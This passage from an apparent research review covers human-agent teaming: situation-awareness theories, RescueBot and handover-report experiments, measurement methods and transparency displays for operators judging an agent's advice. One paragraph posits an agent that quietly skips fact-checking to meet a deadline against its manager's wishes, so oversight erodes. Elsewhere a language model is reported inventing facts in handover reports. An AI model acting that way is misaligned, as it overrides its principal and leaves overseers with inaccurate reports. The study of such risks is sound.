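The Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for infantry, was an early step toward this. Its display included the robot's estimate of what the squad was doing. If the display showed the wrong activity, a soldier could tell that the robot's next choice would be based on a mistake, but could not correct the mistake through the display. The 2018 paper proposed adding controls for making such corrections and testing them later.

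Chen and coauthors hoped that two-way exchange would also make people less passive. They cite a study of a flight-planning aid by Smith, McCoy and Layton, in which 36% of the participants who saw the aid's poor recommendation before exploring for themselves then chose it. Someone who has to tell the agent which constraints matter has a reason to think about them first. This idea is plausible, but the three research programs in the paper did not test it. Holder and colleagues note that far fewer studies have examined disclosure from the human to the agent than from the agent to the human.

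### Experiments with a rescue robot

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, reports evidence on human-agent teams in which both sides send messages. In one experiment, 72 people each worked with a simulated robot, RescueBot, to find eight victims in a building and deliver them in a set order within ten minutes. They pressed buttons to tell the robot which rooms they were searching and whom they had found. The robot stored these messages and adjusted, for example by going to a different room.

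Verhagen varied what the robot disclosed. One version was silent except when it needed help. A "transparent" version reported what it was doing and what it had found, and an "explainable" version added reasons. An adaptive version mostly gave each reason only once and dropped less important messages when time ran short. Eighteen people worked with each version.

Everyone did the task twice. In the low-interdependence round, person and robot each had four victims and a separate drop-off point. In the high-interdependence round they delivered all eight to one point, and the robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured baby boys from girls. Verhagen paused each round twice to ask eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and which rooms it had searched. The average shares of correct answers were:

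| Version of the robot | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |

In the low-interdependence round, all three robots that communicated left people significantly better informed than the silent one. In the high-interdependence round, only the explainable robot did. Verhagen suggests that people who depend on a robot watch it more closely anyway, so its messages add less.

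The rise between rounds is harder to interpret because three of the eight questions changed. In the high-interdependence round, two of those three asked which victims the robot could not carry or identify. These are lasting facts about the robot, which belong more to a mental model than to situation awareness, and even the silent robot revealed them whenever it asked for help.

The messages did not measurably add to workload or significantly improve team performance. People who scored higher on the questions tended to be on better-performing teams, and the link was stronger when the person and robot depended on each other. People who sent the robot more messages also tended to be on better-performing teams. In the high-interdependence round, each extra message was associated with a score 0.7 points higher on a 100-point performance scale. This is a correlation, and more capable players may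 simply have sent more messages. People also sent more messages in the high-interdependence round than in the other, but only if the robot was communicating too.

The experiment measured the person's awareness of the robot, which is one side of shared situation awareness, but not how accurately the robot's record described the person. Because every participant had the message buttons, the experiment also could not isolate the effect of the human-to-robot channel.

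A second experiment, with 80 people, tested how joint work affects trust after a mistake. Verhagen assigned 20 people to each of four arrangements: both partners could do everything alone, each had separate jobs, working together was optional but faster, or every action required both. Three times during the search, the robot advised the player about approaching rain. The second time, it wrongly predicted light rain, and the player could lose ten points as a result. The robot then explained the error and apologized.

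| Arrangement | Trust before the error (1–5) | After the error | After correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 |
| Separate jobs | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 |
| Joint work optional | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 |
| Joint work required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 |

Trust recovered to a level statistically indistinguishable from its starting point in the first two groups, but not in the two that worked jointly. This does not show that joint work does lasting damage, since the group that had to work jointly ended with the highest trust of all and fell short of recovery only because it had started higher. Differences between the groups were not significant at any single point. Verhagen's more interesting result is that trust tracked the robot's actual trustworthiness most closely in the two joint groups, which suggests that acting together gives people better evidence about a partner.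 Verhagen describes this as first evidence, which seems right for groups of 20.

### Does a team need the same picture?

Some researchers think shared SA is the wrong goal. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues developed the theory of distributed situation awareness, which treats awareness as a property of the whole working system, including its instruments. Each person or device holds part of that awareness, and the parts have to be compatible but need not be the same.

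The theory is persuasive for large operations, where no one could know everything and trying to would overload everyone. The same fact also means different things in different jobs. Falling oil pressure is a fault to an engineer and a reason to change course to a captain, and both would do their jobs worse if they had to interpret it the same way. On this view, each fact must reach the member of the system who can use it, in time and in a usable form.

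The Royal Majesty fits this account well, because the GPS receiver's message that the position was invalid reached the autopilot, but the autopilot never checked for it. Someone who starts from shared SA would want the officers to know that the position was an estimate, while someone who starts from distributed SA could accept an autopilot that checked the message and sounded an alarm, even if the officers never understood the receiver.

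Shared and distributed SA are closer than the dispute suggests, because Endsley's definitions already leave most facts unshared. The two accounts differ over the information that both teammates need. In the house search, shared SA requires the soldier and robot to use "searched" in the same sense, while distributed SA requires only that the soldier's "not finished" becomes a task on the robot's list.

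Handovers between shifts offer some evidence. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Clark and colleagues that compared handover methods in several industries from the distributed viewpoint. With SBAR, a common hospital checklist, the outgoing nurse or doctor gives an interpretation of the patient's condition. With PRAWNS, an air traffic control checklist, the outgoing controller passes on only facts, such as the runway in use and the air pressure, and the incoming controller works out what they mean. So a successor can take over without the predecessor's interpretation. But controllers' similar training gives them much the same mental models before the handover starts, and an agent may not have that background.

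Nancy Cooke's theory of interactive team cognition places a team's awareness in the communication between its members. It treats awareness as something the team does, so testing what each member knows can miss it. Two teams with equal knowledge in routine conditions may differ greatly in how quickly they spot a surprise, pass on the news and adjust. Researchers in this tradition therefore disturb the task, for example by cutting a communication link, and watch how the team copes.

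Verhagen's results give this some support, since the number of messages people sent predicted team performance even after accounting for their awareness scores. Earlier research had linked more messages to worse performance, though, so the number of messages alone is a poor guide. Cooke's theory would focus on who told whom what, and when.

| Account | What went wrong in the kitchen | What should help most |
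|---|---|---|
| Shared SA | Soldier and robot had different information about the same room | A common map, with one meaning for "searched" |
| Distributed SA | The soldier's knowledge never reached the robot as a job to do | A reliable route for that one fact |
| Interactive team cognition | The soldier did not announce the interruption, and the robot did not ask | Practice at reporting and checking when plans break down |

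An experiment could test shared SA, distributed SA and interactive team cognition against each other by giving one set of teams a full common map, another only their own facts plus automatic alerts, and a third extra practice with disruptions. If performance depends on shared SA, the teams with the map should do best wherever roles overlap heavily. Distributed SA predicts that the teams with alerts would do as well with less to read. Interactive team cognition predicts that the practiced teams would cope best with surprises, and that quizzes on the facts would not identify them. The National Academies committee cites several studies in which shared SA predicted team performance, but lists how much of it people need with AI systems as a research question.

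### Handover reports

Handing over a half-finished task is a hard case for all three accounts, because the outgoing worker may be gone when questions come up. Bishop and colleagues start from the two incomplete sources that usually survive. The system's logs are precise but miss conversations and intentions, while the worker's report covers those but is subject to lapses of memory.

Thirteen students played a ten-minute game loosely modeled on a hospital ward. Each player fetched items and carried messages for five patients, was interrupted by a two-minute memory task, and then had five minutes to write a report for a successor. The logs recorded movements and deliveries but no dialogue.

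The researchers' software turned both sources into lists of simple facts, such as who was in which room and what they needed. It labeled each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or disputed, and removed facts that later events had made outdated. A language model then wrote the report from the remaining facts and their labels. The researchers scored every report by how much searching it would save a successor and how much effort its errors would waste.

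The combined reports saved a median of 549 units of search, compared with 159 for the players' own reports, and significantly more than reports based on logs alone. The combined reports lost 46 units to errors, and the players' own reports lost 136. The log-only reports had a median loss from errors of zero, so including the players' accounts added both useful information and mistakes. Most of the remaining mistakes could not be ruled out using the logs.

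Giving the same two sources directly to the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, saved about as much search as the structured method but raised the penalty for errors to 180 units, partly because the model invented facts. The structured method lost this advantage with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which did slightly better with a direct prompt than with the software. Its remaining advantage is that people can inspect how it settled each conflict, but the finished reports did not label which facts were confirmed, so a reader could not tell a logged delivery from a vague memory.

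No successor ever used the reports, so the savings are estimates. The scoring also ignored advice. About 35% of the clauses in the players' reports were know-how, such as a warning to remember each medication because the player would need it again. The software mostly omitted know-how. Bishop and colleagues propose that in future reports the system reconstruct the current state and then include the human's advice word for word, marked as unverified.

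They also chose not to model the recipient, because the next worker may not yet be known at handover. The committee's recommendation that an agent keep a model of its teammate therefore works much less well for the next worker than for a partner who is present.

### Tool or teammate?

Some researchers object to describing people and automated systems as teams. McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, put the question to an online forum of human-factors researchers. According to his summary, the objectors think these systems lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness, so they cannot do what a teammate does.

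The strongest argument against the word "teammate" concerns its effects on people. Stephanie Tulk Jesso pointed out in the discussion that just giving a self-driving car a human name and voice can raise people's trust in it and their estimate of its competence. Christopher Miller observed that people who hit their thumb with a hammer blame themselves, but tend to blame a computer or robot when something goes wrong. Calling the robot a teammate could therefore encourage misuse and make it less clear who is responsible for the kitchen. A tool's designer can aim for the simpler goals of predictable behavior, clear limits and a person who stays in charge.

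Cooke defended the term in the same discussion. By the usual definition, team members depend on one another, have different roles and work toward a common goal. A machine can meet that description without being humanlike or in control. She suggested thinking of machine teammates as another species, much as search teams work with dogs. Michael Rayo thought both labels were misleading because "tool" hides how much a machine that draws conclusions shapes its user's thinking. Stephen Gilbert found the labels unhelpful and cared only about whether people have an accurate mental model of what the agent can do.

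Whether agents are tools or teammates affects how they should be designed. If they are tools, designers should focus on predictability and controls, because an agent that guesses at its user's state adds another source of error. Teammates, however, need such guesses to learn to help without being asked. Verhagen's first experiment gives some support to those who doubt that agents are teammates, because trust and team performance both fell when people and the robot depended on each other more. But Verhagen created that dependence partly by taking abilities away from the robot, so the result may reflect the robot's limits more than the effects of partnership.

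*Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels: assistance to humans, human-AI teaming, and advanced automation. EASA divides the middle level into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). Under its definitions, a cooperating system helps users reach their own goals under a fixed division of tasks, which does not require shared SA. A collaborating system works with the user toward a joint goal and can renegotiate who does what, so it must be able to share SA. By that standard, a robot needs little common picture with the soldier if it always takes the ground floor and the soldier takes the upper one, but it needs a good one if they swap rooms as the search unfolds.

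Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues also ran a short workshop with 20 people working on digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. One question it raised was whether the participants' products needed teaming at all or could remain tools. The researchers concluded that current levels of automation in their field were too low for effective teaming.

Agents that plan over long periods make collaboration more likely but shared SA harder to maintain. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that team SA theory assumes teammates' goals and ways of working stay fairly stable, so that repeated updates bring their understanding of the situation closer together. An agent built on a language model can revise its plan midway, give fluent but weakly supported explanations, and behave differently after a software update.

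Lou and colleagues propose that researchers measure "projection congruence," the degree to which human and agent expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. Suppose a manager and an agent agree that a report is due on Friday and is half finished. The agent plans to skip the fact-checking to meet the deadline, while the manager would rather be late. Their awareness matches at levels 1 and 2 but differs at level 3, and the manager may not find out until Friday. Lou and colleagues warn that in such cases people can feel well informed while losing oversight. Their paper is conceptual and has no data, but researchers could test the measure by asking both sides at intervals what they expect to happen and which goal should give way, and seeing whether the answers converge or diverge.

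## How awareness, workload and trust are measured

Lou and colleagues' idea of asking a person and an agent at intervals what they expect builds on the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley described in 1988 and researchers have used with people since. In SAGAT, a researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant what was happening. Other methods let the work continue, or have people rate their own awareness. The choice of method matters because a transparent display can appear to help on one measure but not on another.

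### Testing what people know

Suppose researchers want to know whether the full plan A screen gives the operator at the base better situation awareness (SA) than a bare recommendation. With SAGAT, they list what the operator needs to know and write questions at each of Endsley's three levels. They stop the simulated watch at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the displays, and ask questions like these:

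- Where is Panther now? (perception)
- Which vehicles have enough fuel to search for an hour? (comprehension)
- Which vehicle will have to leave the fence first? (projection)

After the operator answers, the simulation resumes until the next random stop. The correct answers come from the simulator's record or from experts who know the whole scenario. The score is the share of questions the operator answers correctly. It is best reported by question or by level, because a display may improve projection without changing perception.

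Endsley found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory across the studies that checked, although blanking the displays before asking questions makes SAGAT look like a memory test. Still, an operator who hasn't memorized a fuel level, because the gauge is always in view, may do the job well and get the question wrong.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic control, measures awareness while the displays stay on. A signal tells participants that a question is waiting, and they accept it when ready and answer while continuing to work. Researchers score whether the answer is right and how long it took. Participants who already know the answer respond at once, those who know where to look need a glance, and those who have lost track have to search. But busy participants put questions off until they are less busy, so researchers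 learn least about the busiest moments, and a slow answer may reflect workload instead of poor awareness.

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate themselves after the task. In the short version, they rate from 1 to 7 how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they could supply, and how well they understood what was happening. The score is understanding − (demand − supply), so it mixes awareness with workload by design. An operator who rates understanding 6, demand 5 and supply 4 scores 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. If the same operator understood just as much on a busier night but rated demand 7, the score would fall to 3.

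People also cannot report what they have missed. The second officer of the Royal Majesty, who told the master that the ship had passed the buoy, would presumably have rated his own awareness highly shortly before the ship ran aground. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. SART ratings do go up with confidence, and people who have just performed well may rate their awareness too generously.

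The two kinds of measure gave different results in *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020), which studied an agent that helps a helicopter crew plan missions with uncrewed aircraft and steps in when the crew is overloaded. When the researchers added symbols for the agent's reasons, projected outcomes and uncertainty, SAGAT scores improved but SART ratings did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their SA more than SA itself. If so, the symbols improved the crews' SA but not their confidence in it.

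Only nine of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review measured SA, and those nine used four different instruments. When SA improves in one experiment but not in another, the difference in instruments may be part of the reason.

SAGAT scores can mislead when the screens being compared show different information. If researchers ask why the agent passed over Bison, operators with the full plan A screen can answer, while those with the bare recommendation can only guess. The higher score shows that people read the extra lines. To find out whether they also understand the situation at the fence better, researchers need to ask about things that both screens showed, such as the man and the fog.

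### SAGAT compared with SPAM

Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM on three criteria in a 2021 meta-analysis. Sensitivity was the percentage of studies in which the instrument detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between experts and novices. Intrusiveness was whether the questions themselves harmed performance or raised workload. The third criterion was how well scores predicted performance.

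| Test | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected the expected difference | 85.5% | 64% |
| Studies in which the questions did harm | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with performance | 0.46 | 0.41 |

SAGAT's sensitivity rose to 94% in the 64 studies that used it as Endsley intended, by actually stopping the task, testing enough participants, and analyzing questions or levels of awareness separately. Based on this and other evidence, *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as current best practice, though some reviews it covers raise the concern that stopping a task may change both performance and awareness.

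Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found a serious flaw in the third row. Endsley counted a paper as showing that SA predicts performance if it reported at least one statistically significant positive correlation, regardless of how many of its other correlations were not. The averages then used only correlations that were significant or nearly so. Endsley argued that not every aspect of SA is relevant to every measure of performance. That is true, but Endsley judged which correlations were relevant by their results.

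Most papers reported several correlations, which makes the rule easy to satisfy. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median here, one test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. With three tests, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%.

Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 correlations reported in full in 38 of the same papers. The average correlation between SA and performance fell from 0.46 to 0.29, which means that SA scores accounted for about 8% of the variation in performance. The results varied so much that a new correlation could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.19 and 0.66. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers mentioned another 139 results without giving the figures, mostly or entirely because the results were not significant.

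So the 47 studies in which Endsley found that SA predicted performance are weak evidence of how strong the link is. When the same critics later ran a systematic review of 678 correlations from 77 papers, the average correlation for every SA measure was again only medium-sized. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate association. The link is real but too weak for a designer to treat better SA as proof of better performance.

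The correction was smaller for SPAM than for SAGAT, which removes SAGAT's apparent advantage in predicting performance. SAGAT's lead on the other two tests is less certain than the table suggests. According to Bakdash and colleagues, Endsley's sensitivity figures also rest on finding at least one significant result, and the count of harmful questions treats a non-significant effect as no effect, which is unsafe in small studies. Sensitivity is also hard to judge because, when a study finds that a transparent display made no difference to SA, the instrument may have missed the difference or the display may not have worked.

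### Scoring a person and an agent on the same questions

The National Academies committee considers shared SA easier to measure objectively than shared mental models. Researchers can pause the task, ask each team member the same SAGAT questions, and compare the answers. For an agent, they can look up the answers in its logged state from when the task was paused.

Return to the soldier and the robot searching a house. The questions cover only facts that both of them need. The figures are illustrative.

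| Question | Truth | Soldier | Robot's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the kitchen fully searched? | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Is the bedroom fully searched? | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Is the bathroom fully searched? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is the living room fully searched? | No | No | No |
| 5. Is the pantry fully searched? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Can the team leave by the back door? | No | Yes | Yes |
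| 7. How many people has the team found? | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8. Can the team leave by the front door? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Who searches the living room? | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| 10. Who searches upstairs? | Soldier | Soldier | Nobody |

The soldier is right on six of the ten questions, an accuracy of 60%, and the robot's log is right on five, or 50%. Their answers match on six questions (3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9), so agreement is 60%. Shared accuracy, the share of questions on which both are right, is only 40%, because two of the matching answers, about the pantry and the back door, are wrong.

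When two teammates make the same mistake, it usually has a common source. Perhaps both are using an old floor plan that shows the back door as clear. A researcher who scored only agreement would count their matching answers about the door as a success, even though nobody on the team is in a position to notice the mistake. On question 7, each has counted only the people they found themselves, so comparing their answers would at least show that something was wrong.

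Now suppose a designer gives the soldier a screen showing the robot's map and assignments, and the soldier simply adopts everything on it. Agreement rises to 100%. Shared accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, because the soldier now knows that the bedroom is done. But the soldier's own accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, and the number of questions that at least one of them gets right falls from seven to five. Neither of them now knows that the kitchen is unfinished. Researchers who measured only agreement or shared accuracy would conclude that the screen was an improvement.

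Researchers therefore need all of these scores. They should sometimes weight the ten questions differently, since a wrong answer about the kitchen could lead to a death. They also need to account for matches that happen by chance. If all ten questions had two possible answers, a person with 60% accuracy and a log with 50% would match half the time on average, even if their errors were unrelated.

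An agent's log may not amount to awareness. In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue that autonomous systems cannot share SA with people because they have too narrow a range of responses for complex situations, cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise, and lack anything like the feedback that pain and pleasure provide.

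The scores are still useful if the robot's column is read as a record of stored information, but that information may not affect what the robot does. The inputs to the Royal Majesty's autopilot included a warning about its position data, which did not change the steering. A better test of an agent would also change a fact, such as marking the kitchen unfinished, and check whether the robot goes back.

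### Workload

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate the task from 0 to 100 on six scales. They then choose, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight.

An operator at the base might give these answers:

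| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance (100 is failure) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |

The weighted ratings add up to 855, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 57. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which would give 44 for the same operator.

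A total workload score may not show which ratings changed. In one transparency experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, workload rose mainly because participants gave higher ratings for physical demand, although they were sitting at a screen. The researchers thought the participants, who had more text to read, may have counted the reading as physical work. In another experiment in the review, the researchers used two workload questionnaires but did not report the results of either.

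Eye tracking records how long people's eyes rest on each part of a display and how wide their pupils are, without asking them questions. Two of the transparency experiments in the review measured fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still. Fixations grew longer as the display showed more in one experiment, but did not differ in the other. Longer fixations can mean that a display is taxing, or that people are reading the new information, as its designers hoped. Pupils widen with mental effort but also respond to light, so a brighter screen can change pupil size without changing workload.

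Researchers can also measure workload through behavior by giving people a second task, such as answering radio calls, and seeing how much worse they do at it when the main task gets harder. However, the second task may disturb the main one.

### Trust

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published a widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, some about whether the system is dependable and others about whether it is deceptive or harmful. The answers measure people's attitude to the system as a whole, but calibrated trust concerns each particular case, so researchers also have to observe what people do.

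Suppose the planner at the base recommends 20 plans, of which 15 are good and five are bad. Two operators both rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and both accept 15 plans. One accepts exactly the 15 good ones. The other accepts 11 good plans and four bad ones, making four errors of misuse and four of disuse. Neither the questionnaire nor the acceptance rate distinguishes the two operators. Researchers have to compare each decision with the quality of the plan. Signal detection measures then separate an operator's ability to distinguish good plans and bad ones from a general readiness to accept.

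Observed reliance is also an imperfect guide to trust. An operator with 20 seconds to decide may accept a plan while doubting it, and one who trusts the planner completely may still check every plan because the rules require it. Repeated trust ratings come closer to measuring calibration than a single score at the end, if researchers compare them with how trustworthy the system actually was, as Verhagen did.

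### The folk model objection

Some critics question the concepts that the instruments are meant to measure. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that human-factors research relies on everyday ideas presented as science. Their main example was complacency, but they made the same charge against SA. In their view, a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a phenomenon into measurable parts. They also argued that such a model cannot be proved wrong and that people soon apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

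An accident report is circular if it says a ship ran aground because its officers lost SA and then cites the grounding as evidence that they lost it. Dekker has since added the moral objection that investigators and courts now accuse people of "losing situation awareness" as if this were a cause and a failing. The grounding of the Royal Majesty can be explained without the term, because the NTSB described the loose cable, the tiny letters, the silent alarm and the unconfirmed buoy. Adding that the officers lacked SA summarizes those findings without explaining anything more.

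Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending SA, workload and trust together. They cited a large body of experiments in which researchers had measured all three through behavior, physiology and ratings. They also argued that the three are distinct from performance. A pilot may know how low and slow the aircraft is and still be unable to save it, while an inattentive crew may land safely by luck. If SA can be high when performance is poor, it is not just another name for good performance, and a claim that it predicts performance can turn out false.

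The reply works for SAGAT, because researchers collect the answers before they know how the task will end. It works much less well for SART, since people may base their ratings on the outcome. Bakdash and colleagues' critique shows that measuring a concept does not by itself make claims about it testable. If researchers keep only the correlations that support the theory, no result can count against it. When they include every result, the theory can be tested, and the evidence gives it modest support.

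Part of the objection still stands, because a SAGAT score depends on which questions the researchers choose. Two laboratories can ask about entirely different facts and both call the result "SA". Treating the score as a quiz result on named facts avoids most of this difficulty. A finding such as "operators with the new screen knew more often which vehicle would run out of fuel" is clear whether or not situation awareness exists as a single thing in the mind.

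If Dekker and Hollnagel were entirely right, SA scores, workload ratings and trust questionnaires would no longer count as evidence on transparency. The remaining evidence would be whether people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, how quickly they respond, whether they notice faults, and whether they complete the mission. The lumberjack effect would still hold in its main form, since Onnasch and colleagues measured performance before and after the automation broke down.

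Studies in which people respond to an agent's proposals therefore provide the most reliable evidence, because researchers can mark each response right or wrong. Studies of monitoring are less reliable. In six of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants monitored the agent but never had to step in. Some had another task, such as looking out for threats, but researchers could not observe whether knowing more about the agent would have helped them intervene better.

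## Transparency when a person accepts or rejects an agent's advice

Many agents only give advice. For example, the planner at the base recommends plan A, and the operator accepts it or chooses something else. Many experiments on such decisions have students choose between uncrewed vehicles. More transparency usually improved their choices, but in some experiments it made no difference, and in two the participants chose worse.

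### From disclosure to a better decision

Chen and colleagues expect transparency to improve decisions by making operators' trust more accurate. In their account, an agent's reliability shapes the operator's attitude toward it, and the resulting trust affects whether the operator uses its advice. A display that shows the agent's reasoning and its chances of success should bring trust into line with the agent's actual reliability, so that the operator accepts more good advice and less bad advice.

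This chain can break at any point. An operator may ignore the new information, read it but have nothing to compare it with, or doubt the plan but accept it anyway because time is running out. Bhaskara pointed out that researchers had rarely tested the middle of the chain. Of the five experiments in the 2017 review, one measured situation awareness (SA) and none measured whether operators had gained a more accurate mental model of the agent.

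If the theory is right, trust should end up low for an unreliable agent, moderate for a somewhat unreliable one, and high for a perfect one. A rise in trust ratings therefore does not by itself show that a display worked. When an agent is wrong three times in eight and operators come to trust it more, they may have learned when to rely on it, or they may just find it more impressive.

Chen and colleagues list five ways a decision can turn out:

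| Agent's advice | Operator's response | Result | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Hit |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse | Miss |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses correctly | Proper disuse | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses badly | Error | None |

Many experiments leave out the last row because they offer only two plans, and plan B is right whenever plan A is wrong. An operator who doubts plan A therefore already has the correct answer. At a real base, rejecting plan A might mean coming up with a plan C in a hurry, so the experiments probably overstate the benefit of rejecting bad advice.

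### Informative and persuasive displays

Signal detection theory began as a way to study how well observers pick out faint signals from noise. Here the signal is a good recommendation. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of its quality. Good recommendations make a better impression on average, but some bad ones make a better impression than some good ones. The operator accepts any recommendation that makes an impression above a personal cutoff.

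Two numbers then describe the operator. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that good and bad plans make, measured in standard deviations. Someone who cannot tell them apart has a d′ of 0. Bias, written c, shows where the cutoff lies, and a negative value means that the operator leans toward accepting. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

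c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose the planner makes 80 recommendations, 50 of them correct. With the baseline display, the operator accepts 40 of the correct recommendations and 12 of the 30 incorrect ones. The hit rate is 0.80 and the false alarm rate is 0.40, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1.

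Suppose two designers each try to improve the display. One shows the constraints behind every plan, so the operator can see that the planner is treating the service road as closed. The other adds a fluent paragraph praising plan A, no matter what the plan is.

| Display | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.1 | −0.29 | 72.5% |
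| Informative | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.1 | −0.22 | 86% |
| Persuasive | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.1 | −0.86 | 72% |

The persuasive display only lowers the operator's cutoff for accepting advice. The operator accepts six more good plans and about seven more bad ones, so overall accuracy stays almost the same. The display has the highest hit rate, so a researcher who looked only at good advice would rank it first.

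Ranking the displays by acceptance rate would also give the wrong order. The operator accepts 65% of all plans with the baseline display, 64% with the informative one and 81% with the persuasive one. A designer who wanted people to use the agent more would conclude that the informative display had failed.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even when some do more damage than others. Suppose accepting a bad plan (misuse) does three times as much damage as rejecting a good one (disuse). If each error of disuse counts as 1, the baseline operator's 10 errors of disuse and 12 of misuse add up to 46. The persuasive display raises this total to about 60, and the informative display cuts it to 23.

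### Showing reasons and uncertainty

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended one. Participants also received four short messages, such as patrol reports or notes on the commander's wishes, two of which were relevant. Outside information of this kind made the agent's recommendation wrong in three of every eight missions.

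Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty, with faded wedges and icons and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the gains over the simplest one. The last two columns are calculated from these group averages, so they are approximate.

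| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | 86% |

An operator who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time, and people who saw only the plan did little better. Seeing the agent's reasons helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Adding uncertainty information made almost no further difference to how often they accepted good advice, but it raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points. This is consistent with the content of the uncertainty lines, which identified the part of the plan to doubt.

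The improvement did not require extra time or increase workload. Participants said they trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, although the agent was wrong equally often with both. The ratings alone could reflect either calibration or persuasion, but the higher rate of correct rejections is good evidence of calibration. The main weakness is that each person saw only three bad recommendations per display, so individual rejection rates could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

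Kimberly Stowers led a follow-up in a similar base-defense setting, which supplied part of the plan A screen. Accounts of its design differ. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) wrote in *Humans and Autonomy* that the displays gave the plan with reasons, then added projected outcomes, then uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* that the displays gave basic information, then added reasons, then uncertainty. In both accounts, people made better decisions with more information. Barnes and colleagues thought that showing uncertainty most clearly helped people reject bad advice, with a similar trend for accepting good advice. But Bhaskara noted that the first report of the experiment left out the statistics behind its hit rates, so the evidence is stronger for the overall improvement than for which decisions improved.

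This time, people took longer to decide when the display showed more information. Stowers and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra reading and consider it a minor drawback. Perceived workload did not rise significantly.

Showing uncertainty did not significantly raise trust in the follow-up, even though decisions improved. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warned that it might lower trust and usability ratings. The SAT model predicts roughly this pattern, since an operator can make better use of an agent without trusting it more. A designer who relied on user ratings might therefore remove the line showing uncertainty, which most helps people catch mistakes.

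### Choosing between two vehicles

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has used a simpler version of this task in a long series of experiments. Participants choose the better of two vehicles for each mission, with advice from an aid that is sometimes wrong.

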